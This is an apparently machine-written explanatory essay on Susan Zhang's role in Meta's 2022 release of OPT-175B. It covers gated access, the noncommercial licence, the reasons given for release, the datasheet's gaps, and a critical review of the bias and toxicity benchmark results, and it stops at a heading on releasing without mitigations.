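# Susan Zhang and the release of OPT-175B: open models, gated access and responsibility

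## Before May 2022: who could study large language models, and Zhang's part in OPT

OPT-175B is a large language model that Meta AI, the research division of Facebook's parent company, released on 3 May 2022. Meta built it to match GPT-3, which OpenAI had offered since 2020 only as an online service. Meta gave approved researchers copies of OPT-175B under a licence that ruled out commercial use, and let anyone download smaller models from the same series. Susan Zhang, then a research engineer at Meta AI, is the first author of the paper that introduced the series. People were already debating whether outsiders should have access to such models at all, and who is responsible for what they do with them, and that debate has continued since the release.

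### What weights allow and an API does not

A language model takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each word that might come next. Pick a likely word, add it to the text, run the model again, and sentences build up. The probabilities depend on a very long list of numbers inside the model, its weights (researchers also call them parameters). These start out random. During training, a program runs the model over a huge body of text and keeps adjusting the numbers so that the words that really did come next get higher probabilities. With θ for the weights and $w_t$ for the t-th word, training pushes down the quantity

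$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

That formula doesn't mention translation or question answering, but OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model, GPT-2, that had begun to learn both by training on 8 million web pages with this one objective. Researchers differ on how big a "large" model must be. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) uses the term for systems with more than 100 billion parameters, while other researchers use it for models a fifth that size.

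Whoever has the weights can run the model on their own machines. With an API (application programming interface), the user sends text over the internet to the developer's computers and gets text back, but the developer keeps the weights.

API access alone is enough for some research, but it makes studying how a model arrives at its output nearly impossible, because an API gives little beyond the output. With the weights, a researcher can record every intermediate number the model computes, switch parts of it off and see what changes. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, named this kind of study and AI safety research among their main reasons for publishing their model's weights. They also released checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from every thousandth step of training, so that others could follow how the model changed.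 They cited seven works on the limits and ethics of language models that earlier public releases had made possible, including research on how much training text a model memorises.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, on new text, to change its behaviour. The difference between API access and having the weights is less clear here, because OpenAI's API offered some fine-tuning from the start. Customers could supply a dataset to improve the model's performance on a particular task, but only on OpenAI's terms, and OpenAI could refuse them. Someone with the weights needs no permission to fine-tune the model, whether they are a scientist or a propagandist.

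Experiments also need a model that does not change, but OpenAI (2020) told its API customers that it was constantly upgrading its technology. At Meta AI, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, wanted to compare their models with GPT-3, but OpenAI had not published the model size behind each API name, so they guessed from the test scores. They also failed to reproduce GPT-3's results on SuperGLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022), in *OPT*, could not reproduce GPT-3's results on MultiRC, one of its reading tests. On another test, they could only speculate whether the API ran safety controls on top of the original GPT-3.

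The API was not the only cause of this. GPT-3's authors told Artetxe and colleagues privately that they had used a different procedure for SuperGLUE, which a copy of the weights would not have revealed. Some questions also required the training data. Other researchers had found that GPT-J, an earlier open model, did better on sums that appeared often in its training text. Black and colleagues could not check for the same effect in GPT-3, whose weights were closed, or in Meta's earlier models, whose weights were open, because neither developer had released the training data. They also tested GPT-3 only on prompts without worked examples, because they could not afford the paid access needed to run the five-example version.

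### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. It released a version with 117 million parameters but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the dataset. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and phishing. OpenAI acknowledged that other groups had the skill to rebuild GPT-2, but hoped that withholding it would limit who did so first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, left open whether withholding the model was correct, but thought OpenAI had handled it badly and warned of the risks of hinting at dangers without backing them up.

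By May OpenAI had adopted a procedure it called staged release, in which it would publish one size of the model, give people time to assess it, and then decide on the next. That month it released a version with 345 million parameters and shared the two larger ones with partners in AI and security research. It released the version with 774 million parameters in August and the full model in November.

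The staged release did produce evidence. In August OpenAI reported on a Cornell University study in which 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI had also spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated the model. By November the Cornell researchers had scored the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version, and OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to release the full model. However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, by doing so themselves for four ideologies, from white supremacy to anarchism. OpenAI still released the weights, saying it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

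That finding deserves some caution, because a developer cannot see what people do with weights on their own computers, OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and nine months is a short trial. Still, it was the only full test of staged release that anyone had run on a language model of this kind, and it ended with the model publicly available and no known disaster.

OpenAI did not repeat the procedure with GPT-3. When it opened the API in June 2020, the company gave its reasons for not releasing the weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so large and expensive to run that hardly anyone except bigger companies could have benefited from the weights. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse, because OpenAI could cut off a customer who used the model for harassment or spam, whereas a developer cannot adjust access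 to an open model that turns out to have harmful uses.

Whether the revenue argument is persuasive depends on what one thinks of OpenAI's plans for the money. The argument from cost was partly right. Running OPT-175B with Meta's own code took 16 data-centre graphics processors, more than a hobbyist could afford but within the means of a well-equipped university laboratory. The misuse argument has the best evidence, though that evidence came later and from OpenAI itself. In a submission to the US government, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to detect and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using its GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 models. With the weights, those hackers could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with OpenAI.

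Black and colleagues thought the case for withholding models was flawed. They pointed out that the people making it never proposed to stop using the models themselves, and only wanted others not to use them. They also judged that the companies and governments rich enough to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. This is a fair objection to the idea that a closed model is a safe one, but it doesn't address the practical point about cutting off access.

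Academics had to wait for access. The API began as a private beta, and OpenAI ran a separate access programme for researchers who wanted to study misuse, bias and similar problems. In September 2020 the programme had tens of thousands of applicants, and OpenAI said it was starting with "a very limited number" of them, with priority for work on fairness and representation. Those admitted could send prompts to the model but did not get its weights, though OpenAI later counted academic research on the internals of models among the benefits of releasing weights openly.

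### What was already open by early 2022

Researchers outside OpenAI could download several language models. The largest ordinary model with public weights was EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters and ran on one or two high-end graphics cards. It was released in February 2022 under a permissive licence. Smaller models included GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, PanGu-α, with 13 billion, and Meta's own earlier series, which Artetxe and colleagues had released for research use in sizes up to 13 billion. EleutherAI's researchers also knew of Megatron-11B, an 11-billion-parameter model, but its published code did not work.

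Meta's earlier release included a model with 1.1 trillion parameters, many more than GPT-3, but the two counts are not directly comparable. Meta's model was a "mixture of experts", in which each word passes through only a small part of the network, and training it took only about 30 percent more computation than training an ordinary ("dense") model of 6.7 billion parameters. GPT-3 was dense, so the fair comparison was with Meta's dense model of 13 billion parameters. BigScience, an international research workshop, was still working on very large multilingual models that it planned to release openly.

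So there was a gap in open models between 20 billion and 175 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues wrote that every generative model above 100 billion parameters was closed, available only inside the developer's organisation or through a paid API. How much this gap held back research is less clear. Black and colleagues argued that many of the most interesting abilities appear only above a certain size, and that smaller models cannot substitute for larger ones. But the OPT paper cites evidence that sudden jumps in ability can occur far below 175 billion parameters, and the studies of memorisation that EleutherAI listed were done with smaller open models. The clearest loss was that nobody outside a few companies could examine the internals of a model of GPT-3's size, or check claims about GPT-3 against a close copy.

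### Susan Zhang's part in OPT

Zhang's background was in building large computing systems. According to the undated biography on the Computer History Museum's *Susan Zhang* page, she has a mathematics degree from Princeton and worked on quantum computing at Los Alamos and on light-based AI hardware at Luminous Computing. The biography still lists Meta as her employer, but Zhang now describes her work there as past, and her own short career summary lists no current employer.

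Before joining Meta, Zhang worked at OpenAI on OpenAI Five, a system that played the team video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the system improved by playing against itself for ten months and beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Zhang is one of the paper's 25 authors, who are listed alphabetically, and was among those who developed and trained the system. Much of the difficulty was in keeping one enormous training run going while the publisher kept updating the game and the engineers kept changing the model. Restarting each time would have been too expensive, so the engineers built tools to alter the network partway through training and continue, which they did more than twenty times.

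Training OPT-175B required similar stamina. The team used 992 graphics processors, and over two months hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts. When training became unstable, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint, reduced the size of each adjustment to the weights, and tried again.

The OPT paper has 19 authors, and a note marks the first three, Zhang, Stephen Roller and Naman Goyal, as equal contributors. Eleven of the 19, but not Zhang, had also co-written the paper on Meta's earlier models. An appendix on contributions lists only Zhang under "initial planning". It also credits her with working on training infrastructure, training both OPT-175B and the smaller models, writing the paper and, with Christopher Dewan, preparing the code for release. She and Mona Diab, a research scientist at Meta AI, are the two people listed under "Responsible AI conduct", which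 the paper does not define. That heading is separate from "Responsible AI evaluations", the tests for bias and toxicity, which the appendix credits to Punit Singh Koura, Roller and Tianlu Wang.

Very little of the record is Zhang's alone, so it is hard to tell what she herself thinks about openness. The paper's arguments are those of 19 people, four of whom did the writing. Zhang signed the announcement of 3 May 2022 with Diab and Luke Zettlemoyer, a research director at Meta AI. The post lists Joelle Pineau, one of the heads of Meta's AI research at the time, as an adviser on responsible conduct, and her public remarks about the release are her own.

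Only Meta AI's *Applications of Meta’s OPT-175B* (2022), a 26 July update on who had received the model, carries Zhang's name alone. But it appeared on a company website, and she writes as "we". Between October 2022 and April 2023 she also gave talks on OPT at an industry conference, a workshop on neural-network training, and seminars at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon.

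## May to July 2022: what was released, to whom and why

### The release package

Meta required researchers to apply for the weights of only its largest model, OPT-175B. On 3 May 2022 it let anyone download seven smaller models, ranging from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Meta AI promised an eighth, with 66 billion parameters, for later and released it on 23 June as eight files totalling about 125 gigabytes. According to *Meta AI's OPT-66B Is Finally Available*, a news item from Weights & Biases, a maker of machine-learning tools, nobody had to ask for access. The team had trained the smaller models on the same data as OPT-175B and with similar settings, so that researchers could study the effect of size alone.

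Meta also published metaseq, the code that the team had used to train and run the models, and Zhang was one of its maintainers. Zhang and colleagues called the code the "final source of truth" for details missing from the paper, some of which they had considered standard practice and others they had overlooked. According to the project's public page, Facebook Research's *Metaseq* (2022), most of the code is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice.

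The team released the code along with its training logbook, 114 pages of day-to-day notes on crashes, restarts and changes of plan. The university course notes *Infrastructure and platforms for training* quote a reminder from the logbook that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

The paper includes a model card and a datasheet as appendices. A model card is a short standard document on a model's makers, intended uses, exclusions and known limits. A datasheet is a standard questionnaire about how a training dataset was made and what it contains.

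Meta did not distribute the assembled training data. It came to about 180 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from five public sources: unpublished books, web text resembling stories, news articles, a selection from a large collection known as the Pile, and Reddit comments. The team had removed near-duplicate documents and dropped parts of the Pile that made training unstable or seemed unsuitable. It had also kept only the longest chain of comments from each Reddit thread, which cut that source by about two thirds. An outsider who gathered the same five sources could therefore still end up with different text. That outsider could at best approximate an answer to the kind of question that EleutherAI's researchers could not answer about Meta's earlier models, such as whether a model does better on sums it saw often in training.

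### What the licence allowed

The MIT licence covered only the code. Meta released the weights of every model in the series under one noncommercial licence, so someone who downloaded the smallest model without contacting the company accepted the same terms as an approved user of OPT-175B. Weights & Biases described the 66-billion-parameter model as available for "unrestricted download", but the licence still restricted how people could use it. Anyone could download the smaller OPT models, but they were not open source as programmers normally use the term, because an open-source licence lets people use software for any purpose.

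Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) lets users copy, distribute and modify a model free of charge, but only for noncommercial research, which it does not define. The omission matters little to a university, but a company's research lab has to work out when a study that also improves a product becomes commercial.

Users may not use the models commercially or in production, or for military purposes, nuclear technology, surveillance or biometric processing (such as recognising people by face or voice). The surveillance ban explicitly includes research and development, so a university project with no commercial aim could still break it. Users also may not use the models to break the law or infringe other people's rights, download them from a country under US embargo, or help anyone else do any of these things.

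Suppose a doctoral student wants to know whether further training can make a model produce fewer stereotypes. She downloads the 13-billion-parameter model, fine-tunes it on corrected sentences, publishes her results and posts the altered weights for other researchers. The licence allows this because her purpose is noncommercial research. Her fine-tuned model is a derivative work, which she may distribute if she includes the licence text and Meta's copyright notice.

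If a start-up used OPT to write 10,000 imaginary customer complaints, then sold complaint-sorting software trained on them, it would break the licence. The software would contain no part of OPT, but the ban on commercial use extends to any data the model produces.

Meta can end the licence at any time by giving notice, without stating a reason, and a breach ends it automatically. A user whose licence ends loses the right to run the model but still has the files, and the agreement does not require former users to delete them. OpenAI's API customers, by contrast, can no longer use the model once OpenAI cuts off their access.

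The agreement also lets users distribute copies, which fits badly with an application process because it does not limit the recipients to people Meta has approved. Users may not grant sublicences, however, so the legal position of someone with a second-hand copy is unclear. An outside user later converted the OPT-175B weights to another format and posted them, with the licence, on Hugging Face as *OPT 175B NumPy*.

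Users bear almost all the responsibility when something goes wrong. Meta offers no warranty and accepts no liability. It warns that it did not design the models for "high-risk use", meaning any situation where a failure could seriously injure someone, and it counts discrimination and violations of privacy as injuries. It does not forbid such use, but users who go ahead must set up their own safeguards and cover Meta's losses and legal fees if somebody brings a claim. These terms settle who pays, but software companies routinely write similar disclaimers, so they are weak evidence of how the OPT team thought about harm.

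### Who received OPT-175B

In May, Meta invited applications from academics, from people in government and civil-society organisations, and from industry research labs. Zhang's post for Meta AI of 26 July explains how the company chose among them. It gave high priority to applicants who met three conditions:

1. They linked to their earlier publications.
2. They had an email address at an academic institution or industry research lab.
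3. They described their intended research in detail.

Someone at Meta then checked by hand that the information in each request was consistent and accurate before the applicant received a download link. Zhang described this as a gradual rollout that Meta would adjust in response to researchers' feedback before it considered allowing uses beyond research.

These conditions are narrower than the May invitation. A civil-rights group could apply, but it would probably have no publications to link to and no university address, which would have put it behind academic applicants. The checks covered only the applicant and the plan, and the post mentions no follow-up on what people did with the model.

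By the date of the post, more than 4,500 "individuals and institutions" had asked for access, and Meta had approved 668 "entities" in 49 countries. These included about 300 universities and 80 industry research labs, and the post doesn't describe the other 290 or so. The totals for requests and approvals may count different things, so their ratio, about 15 percent, may not be the share of requests Meta approved. If ten people at one university applied separately, for example, they could be ten requesters and one entity. Some requests may also have been waiting for an answer, since the rollout was still under way.

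Zhang listed eleven kinds of work that researchers had proposed, including protein design, theorem proving, data compression, generating ideas for quantum physics and translating languages with little written material. The model card gives "Responsible AI" as the main research purpose of the release, but few of the eleven have much to do with it. The exceptions are moderating online platforms and perhaps analysis of bias in survey interviews, though the latter sounds more like using the model to study surveys than studying the model. Companies naturally choose striking examples for their blogs, so the list may not be representative of what 668 entities planned.

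### Why the team shared the model

Put together, the reasons in the paper and the announcement form an argument with four premises:

1. Researchers do not yet understand the limits and risks of large language models well.
2. Without the weights, outsiders cannot properly study those risks or design ways to detect and reduce harm, so the work stays with the few organisations rich enough to have such models.
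3. The research community as a whole should define terms such as risk, harm, bias and toxicity, and can do so only if it has models to study.
4. Training a model of this size uses a great deal of energy, so sharing one is better than having every lab train its own.

The team concluded from these that it should give researchers the model, on terms that put research ahead of commercial products. Meta AI said it chose a noncommercial licence to "prevent misuse". The team said in the model card that it also hoped the licence would encourage work on problems that companies have little commercial reason to study.

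Few people would dispute the first premise, and the second is sound for research that needs to look inside a model. The third goes too far. The paper cites several surveys from 2021 on the ethical and social risks of language models, which appeared before outsiders could download any ordinary model of this size. People can define harm without access to a model's weights. A shared model helps them test a definition, because several groups can measure the same thing on the same system and compare their results. Meta AI also made this narrower point, which is more convincing. Even so, the "community" that examined OPT-175B was limited to people to whom Meta had granted access.

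None of this explains why the team restricted access somewhere between 66 billion and 175 billion parameters, and they gave no reason for that cutoff. If misuse was the concern, a model with 66 billion parameters could presumably write spam too. The paper's remark that new abilities may appear at much smaller sizes makes the cutoff harder to justify.

Zhang and colleagues estimated that training OPT-175B emitted the equivalent of 75 tons of carbon dioxide, compared with other researchers' estimates of 500 tons for GPT-3 and 380 for Gopher, a DeepMind model. The claim that OPT had one-seventh of GPT-3's carbon footprint comes from these estimates. The team credited newer processors and more efficient code for the difference. The code could explain only a small part of it, since Meta AI reported running its processors only about 17 percent faster than NVIDIA's researchers had on similar hardware.

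A footnote in the paper roughly doubles the 75 tons to include ablations (trial runs that change one setting to see its effect), the smaller models and downtime. The announcement repeats the one-seventh figure without the doubling, although it criticises other labs for not counting experiments. The doubled figure, about 150 tons, is just under a third of the 500 tons estimated for GPT-3. One-seventh may still be about right if the GPT-3 estimate leaves out the same extras, but the team acknowledged that there is no standard way to calculate these figures. Both figures also exclude the energy needed to make the hardware and to run the finished model.

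Sharing a model saves emissions only when a lab uses it instead of training its own. If five labs did so, and would have been as efficient as Meta, the saving would be 375 tons for the final training runs, or about 750 for the whole projects. But Meta's argument for access in the paper is that hardly anyone can afford to train such a model. Most of the 300 universities would never have tried, so giving them OPT-175B prevented no emissions, and their experiments added a little. The access argument therefore weakens the carbon argument, which applies best to industry labs and well-funded research groups. Neither the paper nor the announcement estimates how many of those changed their plans.

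The written records of Zhang's talks are mostly about training and add little about release policy. The abstract of her March 2023 Stanford seminar, in Fu's *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77* (2023), comes closest, with a remark that this work requires computing resources "that many do not have access to". Teague (2022), in *Has It Trained Yet?*, took unofficial notes at her workshop talk of 2 December 2022. By his account, a team of five engineers had three months for the whole project and settled many decisions by debate because it had no formal process for systematic experiments. Full reproducibility was therefore a distant goal, even though the team was apparently the first to publish a large language model's training log. The difficulty of reproducing the model supports the case for sharing weights, because a paper and code were no substitute for the model if another lab could not get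 the same one by following them.

### The guidance the team cited

Zhang and colleagues said the release followed two sets of recommendations. The first was *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), by Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups. The document recommends that individual researchers state in their papers what the work contributes and why they did it, what its consequences might be, and how much computation it used. It also recommends that they make discussion of consequences a normal part of research, but it does not call for them to release weights.

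The OPT team reported its computation very well, with a logbook that went far beyond what the Partnership on AI's guidance requests, and it stated its motives plainly. It covered consequences less thoroughly. The Partnership lets authors cite other people's work for risks that a whole field shares, but wants them to think for themselves about what their own contribution newly makes possible, and to do so more thoroughly for bigger contributions. OPT newly allowed hundreds of outside groups to hold a model of GPT-3's size. The paper discusses biased, toxic and false output at some length, but says hardly anything about what someone with bad intentions could do with the weights.

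The second source was section 3.4, on governance, of *Managing Bias in AI* (2022), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published two months earlier. Catenacci (2022), in *NIST Special Publication 1270*, summarises that section as advising organisations to monitor systems in use, give people a way to report harmful results and seek redress, write down policies and procedures, keep clear documentation, make particular people or teams responsible for harm, and share information. The OPT release fits the advice on documentation and information sharing. Monitoring is nearly impossible once the weights are on other people's machines, and for reporting problems the model card gives three authors' email addresses. The team wrote that it aimed to be "fully accountable for the development lifecycle" of OPT-175B. That covers how Meta built the model. Under the licence,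 users were responsible for what happened afterwards.

So both documents support the logbook and the paperwork. The decision to hand over the weights rests on the team's own argument.

### The model card and the datasheet

In the model card, the team clearly ruled out using OPT-175B in production or real-world deployments, and called it premature for commercial use. The card is vaguer about the model's weaknesses. It lists bias, safety, repetitive text and made-up content, and adds that the model is "not immune from the plethora of issues" affecting large language models, but the measurements are only in the body of the paper. The team wrote the card for OPT-175B, whose users Meta had screened. Anyone could download the 66-billion-parameter model, and on its download page Hugging Face staff wrote their own description and referred readers to the official card by Zhang and colleagues. They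 also added sample completions, which the official card lacks, showing how the jobs in the model's output differed for "the woman" and "the man".

The datasheet has more serious problems. The question of whether the dataset relates to people appears twice. The team first answered that some documents do, such as news articles and Wikipedia entries, but in the section on data collection it answered no. The first answer is right but incomplete, because the dataset also includes Reddit comments, which people wrote and which are sometimes about people.

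The wrong answer matters because a respondent who answers "no" on this form can skip the questions that follow, which ask whether the people concerned knew about the collection, agreed to it and could withdraw. The team marked all of them as not applicable. When asked whether anyone had analysed the dataset's possible impact on those people, the team cited its toxicity and bias tests. Those tests measure what the model writes and don't show what happened to Reddit users' comments.

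The team also wrote in the datasheet that it knew of no tasks for which the dataset should not be used. Yet elsewhere in the datasheet it warned that the text may contain insulting and threatening material, and in the model card it ruled out deploying the model trained on that text. Asked whether anything about the data could lead to unfair treatment of particular groups, and what future users could do about it, the team replied that its method "paves a way" for building large-scale infrastructure for mining datasets, which does not address the question.

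Questions about the dataset's future uses may have seemed irrelevant because Meta was not distributing it, and the team had taken all five sources from other people who had already collected them. But outsiders could not inspect the assembled data, so the datasheet was one of the few places where they could learn about it. Zhang and colleagues partly acknowledged the problem in the paper, writing that the training data needed more scrutiny despite the datasheet and model card.

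## What the launch paper reported about bias and toxicity

Zhang and colleagues suspected that the Reddit comments in the training data, which they described as unmoderated, explained three of their results on bias and toxicity. In most of the tests, they compared OPT-175B with Davinci, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI sold through its API, because the GPT-3 paper had no results for these benchmarks.

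### Recognising hate speech

ETHOS is a dataset of English statements, some of them hateful. The team showed the model a statement and asked whether it was racist or sexist. In most versions the model had to answer yes or no, and in one it could also answer "neither". The team scored the answers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged statements that really are hateful) with recall (the share of hateful statements that the model flags):

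$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

With no worked examples in the prompt, OPT-175B scored .667 and Davinci scored .628. With one example, OPT-175B rose to .713 and Davinci fell to .616. With several examples and three possible answers, OPT-175B scored .812 and Davinci scored .672.

A model can get a respectable F1 by flagging everything. If exactly half the statements were hateful, a model that always answered yes would have a precision of .5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of .667, which is OPT's score without examples. The team did not report how many statements were hateful, so that score may not mean much. The scores with several examples are better evidence that OPT could distinguish hateful statements from the rest. Davinci's result in the yes/no version with several examples is strange, because its F1 fell to .354, far below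 its score with no examples.

### Stereotypes

CrowS-Pairs consists of 1,508 pairs of sentences written by crowdworkers. The sentences in each pair are nearly identical but mention different groups, and one is meant to be more stereotypical. In one pair, either Terrance or Jeff annoys his neighbours with loud rap music. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical sentence a higher probability, so 50 would mean no overall preference for either kind of sentence. OPT-175B scored 69.5 and Davinci 67.2. OPT did worse in seven of the nine categories, tied on disability and did better on religion.

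StereoSet works differently. As *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes it, each item has a context and three possible continuations: a stereotype, its opposite and something meaningless. The language modelling score (LMS) measures how often the model favours a meaningful continuation over the meaningless one. The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of items in which it favours the stereotype over its opposite. A third score, ICAT, combines them:

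$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\ 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A perfect model would score 100, a model that always chose the stereotype would score 0, and one that chose at random would score 50. OPT's overall LMS was 74.8 and its SS was 59.9, so its score was 74.8 × 40.1 / 50 = 60.0. Davinci's LMS was 77.6 and its SS was 60.8, so its score was 77.6 × 39.2 / 50 = 60.8.

Davinci narrowly beat OPT on StereoSet overall because it chose nonsense less often, although its stereotype score was slightly worse than OPT's. On CrowS-Pairs, OPT looks a little more stereotyped than Davinci. The team blamed Reddit training data for the CrowS-Pairs result, but that explanation doesn't fit the StereoSet stereotype scores.

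Neither CrowS-Pairs nor StereoSet is good enough to settle the matter. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues had examined both tests in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (2021), which the OPT team cited when it conceded that its benchmarks might have shortcomings. The concession understated the problem. From samples of 100 items, Blodgett and colleagues estimated that only 3 percent of CrowS-Pairs was free of the flaws they had catalogued. For StereoSet, the figure was 6 percent of the single-sentence items and none of those with a follow-up sentence. Even when they overlooked typos and similar slips, no more than 10 percent passed. Their title comes from a StereoSet item, supposedly about race, that combines a remark about liking Norwegian salmon with a sentence about an exchange student who excels at either art or football.

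Some of the flaws inflate the scores. One CrowS-Pairs item pairs a sentence about a poor Vince with one about a rich Vince, and in both he "had very little money". Any competent model will assign the first version a higher probability, and the scoring counts that as bias. *CrowS-Pairs* (2020), which introduced the test, reported that crowdworkers had validated 80 percent of its examples, compared with 62 percent of StereoSet's. But Blodgett and colleagues also objected that neither benchmark comes with a reason for the target score of 50 or a check of whether differences are statistically significant. OPT's deficit on CrowS-Pairs is about 35 pairs, too few to rank two models on a test with this many bad items.

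### Toxic text and unsafe replies

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The team picked 10,000 at random, had OPT-175B write 25 continuations of each, and averaged the toxicity scores. Under the benchmark's standard procedure, those scores come from Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. OPT's continuations were more toxic than those of Davinci or PaLM, a larger Google model. All three models wrote more toxic text when the prompt was more toxic. The team published these results only as a graph, so the exact size of the gap is hard to determine.

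Two more tests covered conversation. SaferDialogues measures how well a model recovers after saying something offensive, usually by apologising or admitting the mistake. OPT's replies overlapped with the reference replies about as much as those of Reddit 2.7B, an older and much smaller model, and less than those of two chatbots that Meta's researchers had fine-tuned on curated conversations. The Safety Bench unit tests use messages at four levels of sensitivity and score how unsafe the replies are, so lower is better:

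| Model | Safe | Realistic | Unsafe | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B | .033 | .261 | .567 | .283 |
| Reddit 2.7B | .300 | .261 | .450 | .439 |
| BlenderBot 1 (fine-tuned) | .028 | .150 | .250 | .194 |
| R2C2 BlenderBot (fine-tuned) | .022 | .133 | .289 | .222 |

On safe topics, OPT nearly matched the fine-tuned chatbots and did far better than Reddit 2.7B, although Zhang and colleagues called that difference marginal. On unsafe topics, it was the worst of the four models, with a score more than twice BlenderBot 1's. The team concluded that anyone using OPT for dialogue should first fine-tune it on curated conversations, as Meta did later in 2022 to make the chatbot BlenderBot 3. Zhang's team did not run Davinci on either test, so we can't tell from these results whether OPT was less safe in conversation than GPT-3.

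### Reddit comments or OpenAI's filters

The team's explanation was that training on a lot of unmoderated discussion had exposed OPT to toxic language, making it both better at detecting such language and more likely to produce it. This is plausible, because abuse in a thread is often followed by more abuse. It would also explain why OPT did well on ETHOS and badly on RealToxicityPrompts. But the team did not report training a similar model without the Reddit comments and comparing the two, which would have tested the explanation directly.

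If OpenAI's API added safety controls, as the team suspected, the paper was also comparing a product, Davinci, with a bare model, OPT. Controls that blocked or altered some answers could have lowered Davinci's hate speech scores, and might even explain the odd .354. Zhang and colleagues raised this possibility only for hate speech detection, but it matters at least as much for RealToxicityPrompts, where a filter on toxic output would have made Davinci look better than the underlying model. The comparison with PaLM avoids this problem, but PaLM differed from OPT in both size and training data.

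### What Stanford found

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, ran 30 models, including OPT-175B and Davinci, through the same set of tests with the same prompts. The project, known as HELM, was based at Stanford. (The OPT paper thanks Liang and Bommasani for discussions about responsible release, so they were not complete strangers to the project.)

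HELM reversed the launch paper's toxicity result. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) list HELM's figures in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. After non-toxic prompts, 2.4 percent of OPT's continuations were toxic, compared with 3.4 percent of Davinci's. Davinci's rate was the highest of the 30 models. After toxic prompts, the rates were 8.1 percent for OPT and 10.5 percent for Davinci. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in April 2023, Davinci's rates fell to 2.7 and 10.0 percent, while OPT's did not change.

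HELM's results don't refute the launch paper, because HELM used fewer prompts, took five continuations of each instead of 25, and counted identical toxic continuations only once. But they do mean that the ranking depends on how one runs the test. HELM also reached Davinci through OpenAI's API, so any filter in the API did not keep Davinci's toxicity below OPT's. The Reddit hypothesis looks weaker too, because GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI trained on the Pile without OPT's collection of Reddit comments, had rates of 2.2 and 7.8 percent, almost the same as OPT's.

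HELM gave less support to the hate speech result. It tested whether models could identify toxic online comments after seeing five worked examples, and OPT was right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Davinci did little better, at 53 percent at most. Liang and colleagues then made small changes to the comments, such as typos, and counted a model as correct only if it was right on every version. OPT's accuracy fell from 51.3 to 8.8 percent on comments that mentioned Black people, and from 50.8 to 24.3 percent on comments that mentioned white people. A website that used OPT this way to moderate comments would have treated the two groups very differently.

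The way the prompt was written may partly explain these results. On a test of common sense, OPT scored 79.1 percent when HELM presented each answer separately and 30.2 percent when it listed them together, as in a multiple-choice exam. If format can matter that much, neither the ETHOS scores nor HELM's are strong evidence of how well OPT detects hate speech in general.

HELM also found that all 30 models predicted tweets in African American English less well than tweets in white English, a disparity the launch tests had not covered. OPT was the best of the 30 at predicting tweets, but it scored 2.114 bits per byte for African American English and 1.506 for white English (lower is better).

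### How far to trust the scores

All the RealToxicityPrompts results depend on Perspective API, which Google has retrained over the years, often without telling users. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the benchmark's prompts in February 2023, the number classed as toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The toxicity score for a sentence beginning "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from .84 to .11.

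*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective API and concluded that it was never fit for the central role researchers gave it. The service scores text without context, and its makers trained it on labels that did not match their published definition of toxicity. In an early evaluation, they found that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs the service, will shut it down after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat OPT's toxicity test with the original scorer.

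Replacing the scorer would not solve every problem. In *Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation*, Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues (2026) made small changes to RealToxicityPrompts and three other safety benchmarks and tested five newer chat models. When they asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to summarise toxic prompts instead of responding to them, the toxic share of its outputs rose from 3.2 to 18.1 percent. The toxic share fell when they reworded the prompts to suit finance or sport. Most pairs of automatic classifiers agreed on the same output little more often than chance would predict, though some disagreement is to be expected because some of them were built to detect different things. The problem extends well beyond toxicity. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found weaknesses in how well nearly every one measured what it was supposed to measure.

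The evidence shows that OPT-175B, like other models of its time, could produce toxic text, more often after toxic prompts but sometimes after harmless ones. It only weakly supports the claim that OPT-175B was worse than GPT-3.

### The decision to release without mitigations

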